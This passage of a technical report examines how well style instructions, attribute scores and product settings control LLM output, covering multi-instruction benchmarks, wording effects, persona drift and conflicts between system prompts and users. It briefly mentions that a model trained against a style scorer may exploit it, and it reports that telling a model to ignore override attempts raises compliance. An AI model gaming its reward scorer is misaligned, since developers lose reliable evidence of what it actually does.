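| Prompting | 89.5% | 80.0% |
| C3TG without rewriting | 65.2% | 62.2% |
| C3TG, one round | 74.2% | 70.1% |
| C3TG, two rounds | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| C3TG, complete | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on both collections. C3TG's trained models were much worse than prompting until the rewriting began, so most of its success came from feedback and written instructions. A prompted model with the same feedback and number of attempts would be a fairer comparison. Classifiers also guided C3TG's rewriting, which favors it on a classifier-based measure. Human experts rated attribute control almost equally on ROCStories, giving C3TG 4.74 out of 5 and prompting 4.73. On WritingPrompts, C3TG and fine-tuning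 both scored 3.65 and prompting scored 3.24.

C3TG had a larger advantage over prompting when requests conflicted. With fear set to 0.7 and joy to 1.0, it missed its targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for prompting, and it shifted attributes that nobody had asked to change by 0.16, compared with 0.25. For two similar attributes, romance and love, its errors were 0.07, compared with 0.12 for prompting. Li and colleagues tested only one conflicting pair and one overlapping pair, but the results fit the idea that explicit feedback on each attribute helps a model balance them.

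The software in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* can also combine attributes by adding up the changes that each slider makes to the model's word probabilities. Because it measures each phrase separately, the sum can miss wording that would satisfy two requests together but that neither suggests alone. The sliders did have partly separate effects. When the researchers moved a slider, the words the software had linked to it became more or less likely as predicted 81% of the time, compared with 61% when they moved a different slider.

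### Longer lists of instructions

Real system prompts often contain many more than two or three requests. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called ManyIFEval to measure how the number of instructions alone affects performance. It adds between one and ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, to each of 216 writing tasks, and uses software to check whether models follow each one. All ten models tested did worse as the number of instructions increased.

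In one set of results, responses followed all the instructions 57.4% of the time when there were five and 21.3% of the time when there were ten. If failures are independent, these figures imply success rates of about 89% and 86% per instruction. A model can therefore follow each instruction quite reliably and still usually break at least one of ten.

When GPT-4o rather than software judged the responses, the same figures were 81.5% and 65.7%. GPT-4o missed so many failures that the success rate for ten instructions appeared about three times as high as it was. Software can't check humor or politeness, so studies of style usually rely on model judges and may overstate how often a response meets every request.

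Newer models can handle more instructions, but they have the same problem. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 requirements that software could check. GPT-5.5 was the best, and it met every requirement more than half the time until there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Averaged over all the models, the success rate for a single requirement among k was close to

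72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

which gives about 41% for k = 8. Many of the requirements were much stranger than a typical style request, such as avoiding a common letter throughout an essay, so the exact limits don't carry over to style.

Vasileva found that failures to meet different requirements were nearly independent. Two requirements that tended to fail together usually did so because both depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Rearranging the requirements or choosing different pairs would therefore help little. Planning before writing made no difference, and correcting the answer or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more requirements.

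*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the decline to interference between instructions instead. It combined different kinds of requests, such as format, length, citations and tone. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, the share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The two explanations overlap, because in Vasileva's formula each added requirement makes all the others a little less reliable, which is a kind of interference even if no particular pair is responsible. Style requests may also conflict in pairs more than checkable rules do. Labroo and colleagues found that politeness badly reduced clarity but not the reverse, which a general burden of extra instructions would not explain.

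*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) supports a mixture of the two. With 7 to 15 constraints, a model's success varied a lot with the particular combination, and with more than 15, nearly all models did distinctly worse. Most models followed the instructions at the start of a list more reliably, but Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones.

The number of instructions a model can handle also depends on how simple they are. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, on rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could work with about 37 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. A style score is short enough to fit on such a list, but following it affects the whole response, so it is more like Vasileva's harder requirements.

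Training can raise these limits without numeric scores. According to Kutomanov's review, models in RECAST followed complex instructions better after fine-tuning on requests with many constraints. The review also describes AdvancedIF, in which reinforcement learning rewarded Llama 4 Maverick only for meeting every criterion in a rubric and raised its result by 6.7 points. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with style scores, rewarding a model only when it hits every score in a list.

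## Reliability across wordings and long conversations

Developers often test a style request in one wording, at the start of a conversation, with nothing in the context that contradicts it. Users word the request differently, keep talking for many turns, and sometimes ask for the opposite of what the system prompt says. A reliable control signal would give the same result in all these situations, but natural-language instructions often don't.

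### Different wordings of one request

Word counts are a good way to test the effect of wording, because the same number can be requested in several ways. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 100 short factual requests with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They worded each target in six ways and collected three answers to every version. The table shows how often the answers had exactly the requested number of words. It leaves out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers were very short whatever the target.

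| Wording | Exact matches, 11 models |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Three of the negative wordings clearly did worse than the positive one, but the other two did about as well. "Avoid" appears in both the worst sentence and one of the better ones, so the word itself is not the whole problem. A second test on nine of the models compared three positive wordings with the worst negative one:

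| Wording | Exact matches, 9 models |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% |

On average, a positive sentence with the number at the end did almost as badly as the "avoid" sentence, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 hit the target 80.7% of the time with the short positive wording, 35.7% with the number at the end, and 83.0% with "avoid". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding figures were 49.3%, 21.7% and 5.0%. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule such as "phrase requests positively" and has to test each wording on the model in use.

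Ambiguity doesn't explain these differences. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" calls for exactly N words, yet the 11 models produced the right length 36.9% of the time with that wording, compared with 49.2% for the short positive wording in the same test.

Wording mattered less when the target was looser. Six models stayed within 8 to 12 words 89.4% of the time with a positive request and 80.6% of the time with an "avoid" request. When the same models had to answer in a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best, succeeding 20.6% of the time compared with 13.1% for the positive wording, so a phrasing that works for one kind of request may work poorly for another.

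All of these requests were for very short answers, in a single turn and without a system prompt, so the figures don't carry over directly to style. A request for a fairly formal tone is more like the request for a range than the request for an exact count, since many answers would satisfy it. But Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B needed very different phrases to reach the same level of formality, so style requests can have the same problem.

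Software can also search for wordings that work. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit ordinary how-to questions by adding, removing or replacing one concept at a time. An edit succeeded if a second model then answered in fewer than 50 words, a threshold the editing model had no access to. A language model then used about 2,500 edits to write a list of good and bad strategies for the second model. Kalibhat and colleagues improved the list by checking how well it predicted which edits would succeed.

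The lists helped on new questions. With its list, the editing model got GPT-5's answers under 50 words for 86% of questions within four edits, compared with 33% without it. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. The most consistent advice was to state a low word count. The bad strategies for several models included asking for a "brief" or "concise" answer without giving a number or structural limit.

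Other advice differed by model. A limit in characters was listed as a good strategy for GPT-5-mini and a bad one for GPT-5, and a range of words was listed as good for Gemini 2.5 Flash and bad for GPT-5-mini. These entries are a language model's summaries of many edits, not separate measurements, so they are best treated as suggestions to test. The experiment counted any answer under 50 words as a success, which shows whether a wording shortens answers but not whether it produces a particular length. The other tasks were making models fail at mathematics and making images match their prompts less well, so the study doesn't show which wordings control tone.

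### Drift over many turns

A model can follow its system prompt well at first and then gradually return to its usual manner, which researchers call *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt becomes a shrinking part of the text the model attends to.

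The closest test of style is by Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They wrote one system prompt for a sarcastic adviser and another for a cold, machine-like one, each with three sample dialogues. A language model wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, and three models replied to every script under each system prompt and with no style prompt at all. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For sarcasm, the researchers averaged harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For coldness, they averaged empathic language and human-likeness. The table shows how far the styled replies were from the same model's default replies:

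| Style | Model | Early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. Coldness faded in all three models, but 72% to 85% of the initial difference from the default replies remained. Some of that fading probably came from the default replies, which seem to have become less warm over time. For DeepSeek-V3, the cold replies rose by only 0.82 points on both qualities over 100 turns, while the distance from the default shrank by 1.15.

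Both styles faded about twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted from their default manner most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

The experiment by Reani and colleagues may not match a real conversation closely. The user messages were fixed in advance, so nobody reacted to the sarcasm. The software also kept only a sliding window of the conversation, which removed early examples of sarcasm and could have weakened the style. But Gemini's sarcasm persisted under the same conditions, so drift of this size is not inevitable in a long conversation.

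### Repeating the instruction

If a model drifts because its instructions are far back in the conversation, repeating them should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 messages from the student and 14 from the friend. After every four messages, the four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

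The simplest remedy was to repeat the full description of the student three times during the conversation. Another was a short reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. The researchers also tried sending these messages only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point. In a final version, a separate model used the ratings to write a new instruction about the behaviors that had drifted.

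| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repetition slowed the drift but didn't restore the persona. On the fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points after each repeat of the full description and fell by about 5 points in the intervals without one. Each repeat was visible to the model for only one reply, which partly explains its brief effect. In a separate run with five repeats instead of three, the rating still fell by almost as much over the whole conversation.

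The new instructions worked much better, perhaps because they specified exactly what to change. But the model that wrote them was given scores for each of the 18 symptoms on the questionnaire, and the final ratings used the same questionnaire and judges. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect closer attention to those 18 items rather than a more convincing student.

A persona like this is also harder to sustain than a style. A reply can be formal on any subject, but a student may have less reason to mention distraction or unfinished homework once the conversation moves on. An earlier study, *Drift No More?* (2025), found that drift leveled off, and that it did so at a lower level with reminders. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, the ratings without reminders were still falling when the conversations ended at 28 messages, which may have been too few to show a plateau.

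Training is another possible remedy. Leins and colleagues cite 2025 work by Abdulhai and others that used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reward models for staying consistent with their personas, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. As with exact length, training rewarded the behavior the developer wanted and didn't need a numeric control signal.

### Requests that contradict the system prompt

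A user may also ask for a different style from the one the developer chose. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models were inconsistent even in simple formatting conflicts. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of opposing rules about format, wording and tone. For example, the system prompt might call for a formal tone and the user for a casual one. Software checked which rule each reply followed, measuring formality mainly by the use of contractions.

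Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when no request conflicted with them. When a request did conflict with the rule in the system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B followed the rule only 10% of the time, while the best model followed it 96% of the time. How well a model follows a style instruction is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will keep following it when a request contradicts it.

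To test whether models give extra weight to rules in the system prompt, the researchers also put both rules in the user's message. Moving one of them to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, but made Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely and Llama-3.3-70B 26 points less likely to do so.

Many newer models follow instructions more reliably. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on system prompts with rules about language, wording and structure. When users asked for something that conflicted with the rules, the models still followed them 84.5% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 did so 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 91.7%, but Qwen 3 235B only 62.0%.

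Across all the kinds of rules in the study, not just format rules, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. This is another effect of wording, and a developer can use it without any training.

Whether the developer's rule should override the user's request depends on the product. A bank may want its assistant to stay formal whatever the customer says, while a writing tool should probably become casual on request. Attribute scores don't settle this either. In SteerLM's joke test, a low humor score overrode the user's plain request, so a strong control signal can also be unhelpful.

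### What a fixed format changes

A model trained on attribute scores receives every request in the same form, such as "Formality:3", so the wording doesn't vary. But a developer can get the same benefit from a fixed instruction template by testing several sentences, keeping the one that works best, and having software fill in the level that the user picks from a menu. If users type their own requests instead, something has to translate them into a score or a template, and differences in wording can affect the result.

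Training could still make a fixed format more dependable. A template works only as well as the model follows its wording, and the results for Claude Opus and Claude Haiku show how much this can vary. Attribute-conditioned training teaches the model to respond to one format. Developers can also train on a fixed sentence, as Castillo and colleagues did for their worded instructions, so this advantage doesn't depend on using numbers.

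Software can also repeat either kind of request before every response, which keeps the request close to the text it controls however long the conversation becomes. SteerLM's format already does this, since each response has its own line of scores. A few scores are also much shorter than a full description of a style. In the ADHD experiment, the short reminder had less effect than the full description, but it only pointed back to the system prompt. A trained model has learned what its scores mean, so a short line might be enough.

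The scores on earlier turns could also help when a user switches an assistant from a casual to a formal style partway through a conversation. With ordinary prompting, the earlier casual replies remain in the context as examples of how the assistant writes. In SteerLM's format, each of those replies carries its own low formality score, so the model may treat them as examples of that score rather than of the style it should use next. Keeping old instructions beside old replies might do the same for a prompted model.

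A fixed format gives less protection against conflicts, because a prompt can still include a request that contradicts its scores. In Castillo and colleagues' adversarial test, both trained versions of Pythia held up better than stronger models that were only prompted, so the advantage didn't depend on using scores.

None of the studies discussed here measured how well a model trained on attribute scores keeps a style over many turns. The drift experiments tested prompted models, and the SteerLM experiments measured humor and toxicity in single replies. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same conversations, one with scores and one with a fixed sentence, and repeat the scores or sentence before every reply. If both copies kept the style equally well for 100 turns, the reliability would come from training and repetition rather than from the scores.

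## Explicit style settings in deployed models

Many AI companies offer separate settings for how a model responds, which they would have little reason to do if written instructions controlled everything well. But the settings with documented training behind them mostly control how much work the model does. For tone, OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers who use their newest models to use the prompt.

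A developer may have trained the model on a style setting, or the software may just add a sentence to the system prompt when a user selects it. Users can't easily tell which from the menu, and for several popular settings, the developer hasn't disclosed the method.

| Setting | Values | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Sent with the prompt; model trained on it |
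| gpt-oss reasoning level | low, medium, high | Line in the system prompt; model trained on it |
| Qwen3 thinking switch | /think, /no_think | Text in the prompt; model trained on it |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt conversational mode | on, off | Adds a system instruction |
| OpenAI's verbosity | low, medium, high | Undisclosed |
| ChatGPT characteristics | more or less of four qualities | Undisclosed |
| ChatGPT personality | seven styles | Undisclosed |

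### Levels learned in training

Claude's effort setting is the clearest commercial case of training conditioned on a setting. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the effort level is sent with the prompt and that Claude learned during training how to behave at each level. In the earlier notation, this is P(y | x, v), where v is a single named level instead of a list of scores.

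Effort is a broad attribute that affects how long Claude reasons, how many files it reads and how much it checks its work. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens working it out. A user could request all this in words, but they would have to describe several behaviors and how far to take each.

The levels are ordered, but none corresponds to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioral signal rather than a strict token budget. Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at a given level than Sonnet 5 did, so Anthropic tells developers to retest the levels when they switch models. The meaning of a given HelpSteer verbosity score also shifted when the training data changed.

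The effort setting is also a poor substitute for a style setting. On Claude Fable 5.2, it barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic tells developers to control length and tone through the prompt. Anthropic gives similar advice on length for Opus 5.

The control signal in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, is ordinary text that anyone can see, but it still depends on training. The system prompt contains a line such as "Reasoning: high", which TechRepublic's *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI’s New Open-Weight Models* presents as a trick that users can type themselves. The line works because OpenAI trained the models on three reasoning levels. OpenAI also warns that the models don't work correctly without harmony, the prompt format used in their training.

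Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned a simpler switch. Their training included examples marked "/think", with reasoning before the answer, and others marked "/no_think", without it. *Reasoning effort*, a documentation page from Doubleword, which hosts open models, describes "/no_think" as specific to Qwen, but SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, uses the same two flags in its system prompt. In July 2025, the Qwen team moved away from the switch and released separate thinking and non-thinking models. Training them separately gave better quality, so combining two behaviors in one model can reduce quality even when the switch works.

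### Inserted text and undisclosed mechanisms

The conversational mode in Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is the clearest example of a setting that only inserts text. A developer could get the same result by typing the same instruction, but the setting saves them the work of finding a good one.

OpenAI's verbosity setting is harder to classify because OpenAI has not explained how the value reaches the model. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says the setting controls the default length of answers, with medium as the default. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 receives a line giving the desired verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 5. If so, the three settings become numeric scores much like SteerLM's, and developers can't use the setting to select values above 5.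 The report is unconfirmed, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the model on all ten levels.

The sample answers OpenAI published with GPT-5 are similarly spaced in length. Asked why the sky is blue, the model wrote about 90 words at both low and medium verbosity, and about 260 at high. The low answer was a single paragraph, while the medium one used a short list. The levels therefore don't always change length by equal amounts, though one question isn't enough to establish how the setting behaves in general.

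ChatGPT has the settings closest to this report's subject. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four that users can turn up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Choosing less warmth should make the tone more neutral without changing the response's length or completeness, so warmth has to vary independently of both.

OpenAI illustrates this with two answers about preparing for a job interview. The warm one begins "You've got this", and the neutral one begins "Preparation should include company research". Both are 26 words long, but the neutral answer is much more formal. OpenAI chose these answers as illustrations, so they don't show how often a change in warmth also changes formality in ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues measured the same kind of side effect when models made texts harder to read.

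Users can also replace the default personality with Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI describes in detail how each should sound, but not how the choice is passed to the model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the characteristics probably work as an extension of custom instructions, the box where users describe how they want ChatGPT to respond. That would make them inserted text, although OpenAI could also have trained its models on the same instructions.

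OpenAI's latest developer guidance relies heavily on written instructions to control style. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends the verbosity setting for more consistent control across requests and the prompt for anything specific to a task. It also warns that labels such as "friendly" are ambiguous, and suggests describing concrete choices, such as when to offer reassurance. *Using GPT-6* gives sample instructions for replacing lists with paragraphs and avoiding stock phrases, but describes no numeric setting for tone or formatting.

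### When an instruction disagrees with the setting

OpenAI gives written instructions priority over GPT-5's verbosity setting when the two conflict. If a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, GPT-5 should write five paragraphs at every verbosity level, though their length can vary. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says the model's training covered such cases.

The makers of Cursor, a code editor, needed an exception of this kind. GPT-5 wrote status updates that were too long and code that was too terse, often with single-letter variable names. No single verbosity level could fix both problems, so they set verbosity to low as the default for the whole response and added an instruction asking for high verbosity in code.

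Saved memories and instructions in a conversation can weaken or override ChatGPT's personality setting, and the setting isn't meant to affect content that the user asks ChatGPT to create. For example, a user who has chosen Cynical can still request a polite email to a landlord. An attribute score would need a similar rule about where it applies, because a score for sarcasm could apply to the assistant's own remarks, to a letter it drafts, or to both.

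Qwen3 has two layers of control over thinking. Software can turn thinking off completely by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go, in which case a "/think" flag in the prompt has no effect. If the software leaves thinking on, the most recent flag decides whether the model thinks. There is no comparable way to switch off warmth completely.

The verbosity setting influences how much detail a model gives but does not limit length, so developers need other controls for exact requirements. OpenAI tells them to put any minimum length in the prompt. A separate token limit stops the model, even mid-sentence.

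### A trained number for reasoning length

None of these settings lets a user choose an exact amount of reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to accept one in *L1*. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with targets drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = C − α · |n* − n|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the requested number of tokens, n is the number the model generated, and α is 0.0003. They called this method *length-controlled policy optimization*.

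Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens. A correct 1,500-token answer earns 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85, and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0. A correct answer would have to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to earn less than that wrong one. Correctness therefore counts for more than length, but an answer still earns more the closer it is to the target. In a second version, the number is an upper limit.

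The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, produced an average output length within about 3% of the target on mathematics tests, but the error was 20% to 40% on other subjects. It also solved more problems at short lengths than S1, an earlier method that controls reasoning length by cutting the model off or making it continue. A forced stop can't make a model reason more concisely when it has fewer tokens, but training had taught this one to do so.

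Reasoning length differs from response style because users often never see the reasoning, and they care about its length mainly because it affects cost, delay and accuracy. The training method also works for response length, since LARFT used a similar reward for it and also stated the length in an ordinary sentence.

The reward is harder to apply to style, because rewarding a formality level of 3 requires a scorer that the model may learn to exploit. The larger errors outside mathematics also suggest that a model trained to hit formality levels in business emails might miss them in stories.

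### What became of SteerLM at NVIDIA

NVIDIA released SteerLM's training code in NeMo-Aligner, a library for aligning language models. In 2025 it replaced that library with NeMo RL, which launched with support for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but not SteerLM. The company's research had already moved away from SteerLM.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings and on choices between pairs of responses, then used it to improve Llama 3.1 70B Instruct through reinforcement learning. Users no longer supplied scores in the prompt. This approach brought back the single overall reward that SteerLM's developers had objected to.

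A year later, NVIDIA researchers replaced the fixed list of attributes with written principles. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracts principles from people's comments on responses and records whether each response satisfies them, for example "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The reward model learns to judge a response against a stated principle, so a developer can supply a new principle without adding ratings for it to the dataset.

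Principles can cover far more qualities than HelpSteer's five attributes, and annotators agree more easily on a yes or no than on a rating from 0 to 4. But a yes or no doesn't record degree, so a principle such as "uses a formal tone" can't distinguish formality 3 from formality 4 unless someone writes a separate principle for each level. NVIDIA's change of method is evidence that attribute scores were not the best way to make a generally helpful assistant. It is weak evidence about what works for users who want a precise level of a style, because NVIDIA was mostly pursuing better answers.

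### Costs of training and prompting

Prompting costs little to start but adds a small charge to every response. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million for input cached from an earlier request, and $10 per million output tokens. If a company adds a 300-token style description to a million requests, each with a 400-token answer, the description costs $600 at the full price, or about $30 if nearly all of it comes from the cache, compared with $4,000 for the answers.

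The price of the description depends on where it goes. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI charges the full input rate for text in the separate instructions field, but can cache guidance in the first developer message. A line of attribute scores would take perhaps 30 tokens, so training could save at most about $540 in this example, or under $30 with caching.

Long prompts can hurt performance in ways that are hard to notice. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on coding agents, shortening the system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut total tokens by 41% to 66%. The original prompts contained repeated instructions and unnecessary examples, so a few sentences about tone probably do much less harm.

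Attribute-conditioned training needs labeled responses. HelpSteer had 37,120 responses, and having people rate them would cost about $37,000 if each response took three minutes and raters earned $20 an hour. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so it could rate them for about $4, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens per response. The labels would then reflect how Luna rates humor or formality, and someone would still need to compare a sample with human ratings.

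The training can also be inexpensive for a small model. Cheng and colleagues' method took 11.3 GPU hours on Llama 2 7B, or about $34 at $3 per GPU hour. Training larger models costs much more, and a company can't retrain a closed model unless the model's owner offers fine-tuning.

These figures understate the resources needed because developers have to repeat the work. To add an attribute, they have to score the dataset again and retrain the model, and if they move to a better base model, they have to train that one too. Each time, they also have to check that the model has kept its other abilities, since Llama-3.1-8B lost some of its mathematical ability under LARFT.

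Prompts also need repeated work. OpenAI advises developers to pin the exact model version they use and to maintain tests for their prompts, because even versions from the same family can respond differently. The Cursor team found that an instruction to be thorough, which had helped older models, made GPT-5 search too much on small tasks. "Be concise" may make answers too short on GPT-5.6, which already writes less than GPT-5.5.

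Testing six wordings at five levels of formality, with 100 requests for each combination, would take 3,000 responses. At 400 tokens each, they would cost about $12 on GPT-6.1 Sol, plus the cost of judging. For most developers, that is far less trouble than retraining. Training makes more sense for a company that already maintains its own model, needs the same attributes for years and has measured errors that better prompts don't fix.

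### Why products use a few fixed values

Testing is manageable when settings have few possible values. If users can raise, lower or leave unchanged each of ChatGPT's four characteristics, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 567 with a choice of seven personalities. Testing each of the 567 on 100 requests would take 56,700 responses, which a company could do. SteerLM's seven attributes, with ten levels each, allow 10 million combinations, and the number of possible free-text instructions is unlimited.

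Fixed values are also easier for software to check. A program can reject a misspelled level before generating anything, but it can't easily detect that a user's sentence about tone is unclear. Anthropic's service, for instance, returns an error if a developer tries to disable thinking on Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* gives a related reason for the verbosity setting: developers can change one value instead of rewriting the prompt.

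Changing a setting's value partway through a conversation can also be cheaper than changing the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers raise or lower effort between turns on some models without losing the cached text. Editing the system prompt changes the beginning of the input, so the service has to process the conversation again at full price.

A menu shows chatbot users which qualities they can change and spares them from having to describe a style. The company can also improve how each setting works without asking users to do anything. For example, it could implement "Less warm" as a tested sentence this year, as a different sentence for the next model, and later as a score the model is trained to follow.
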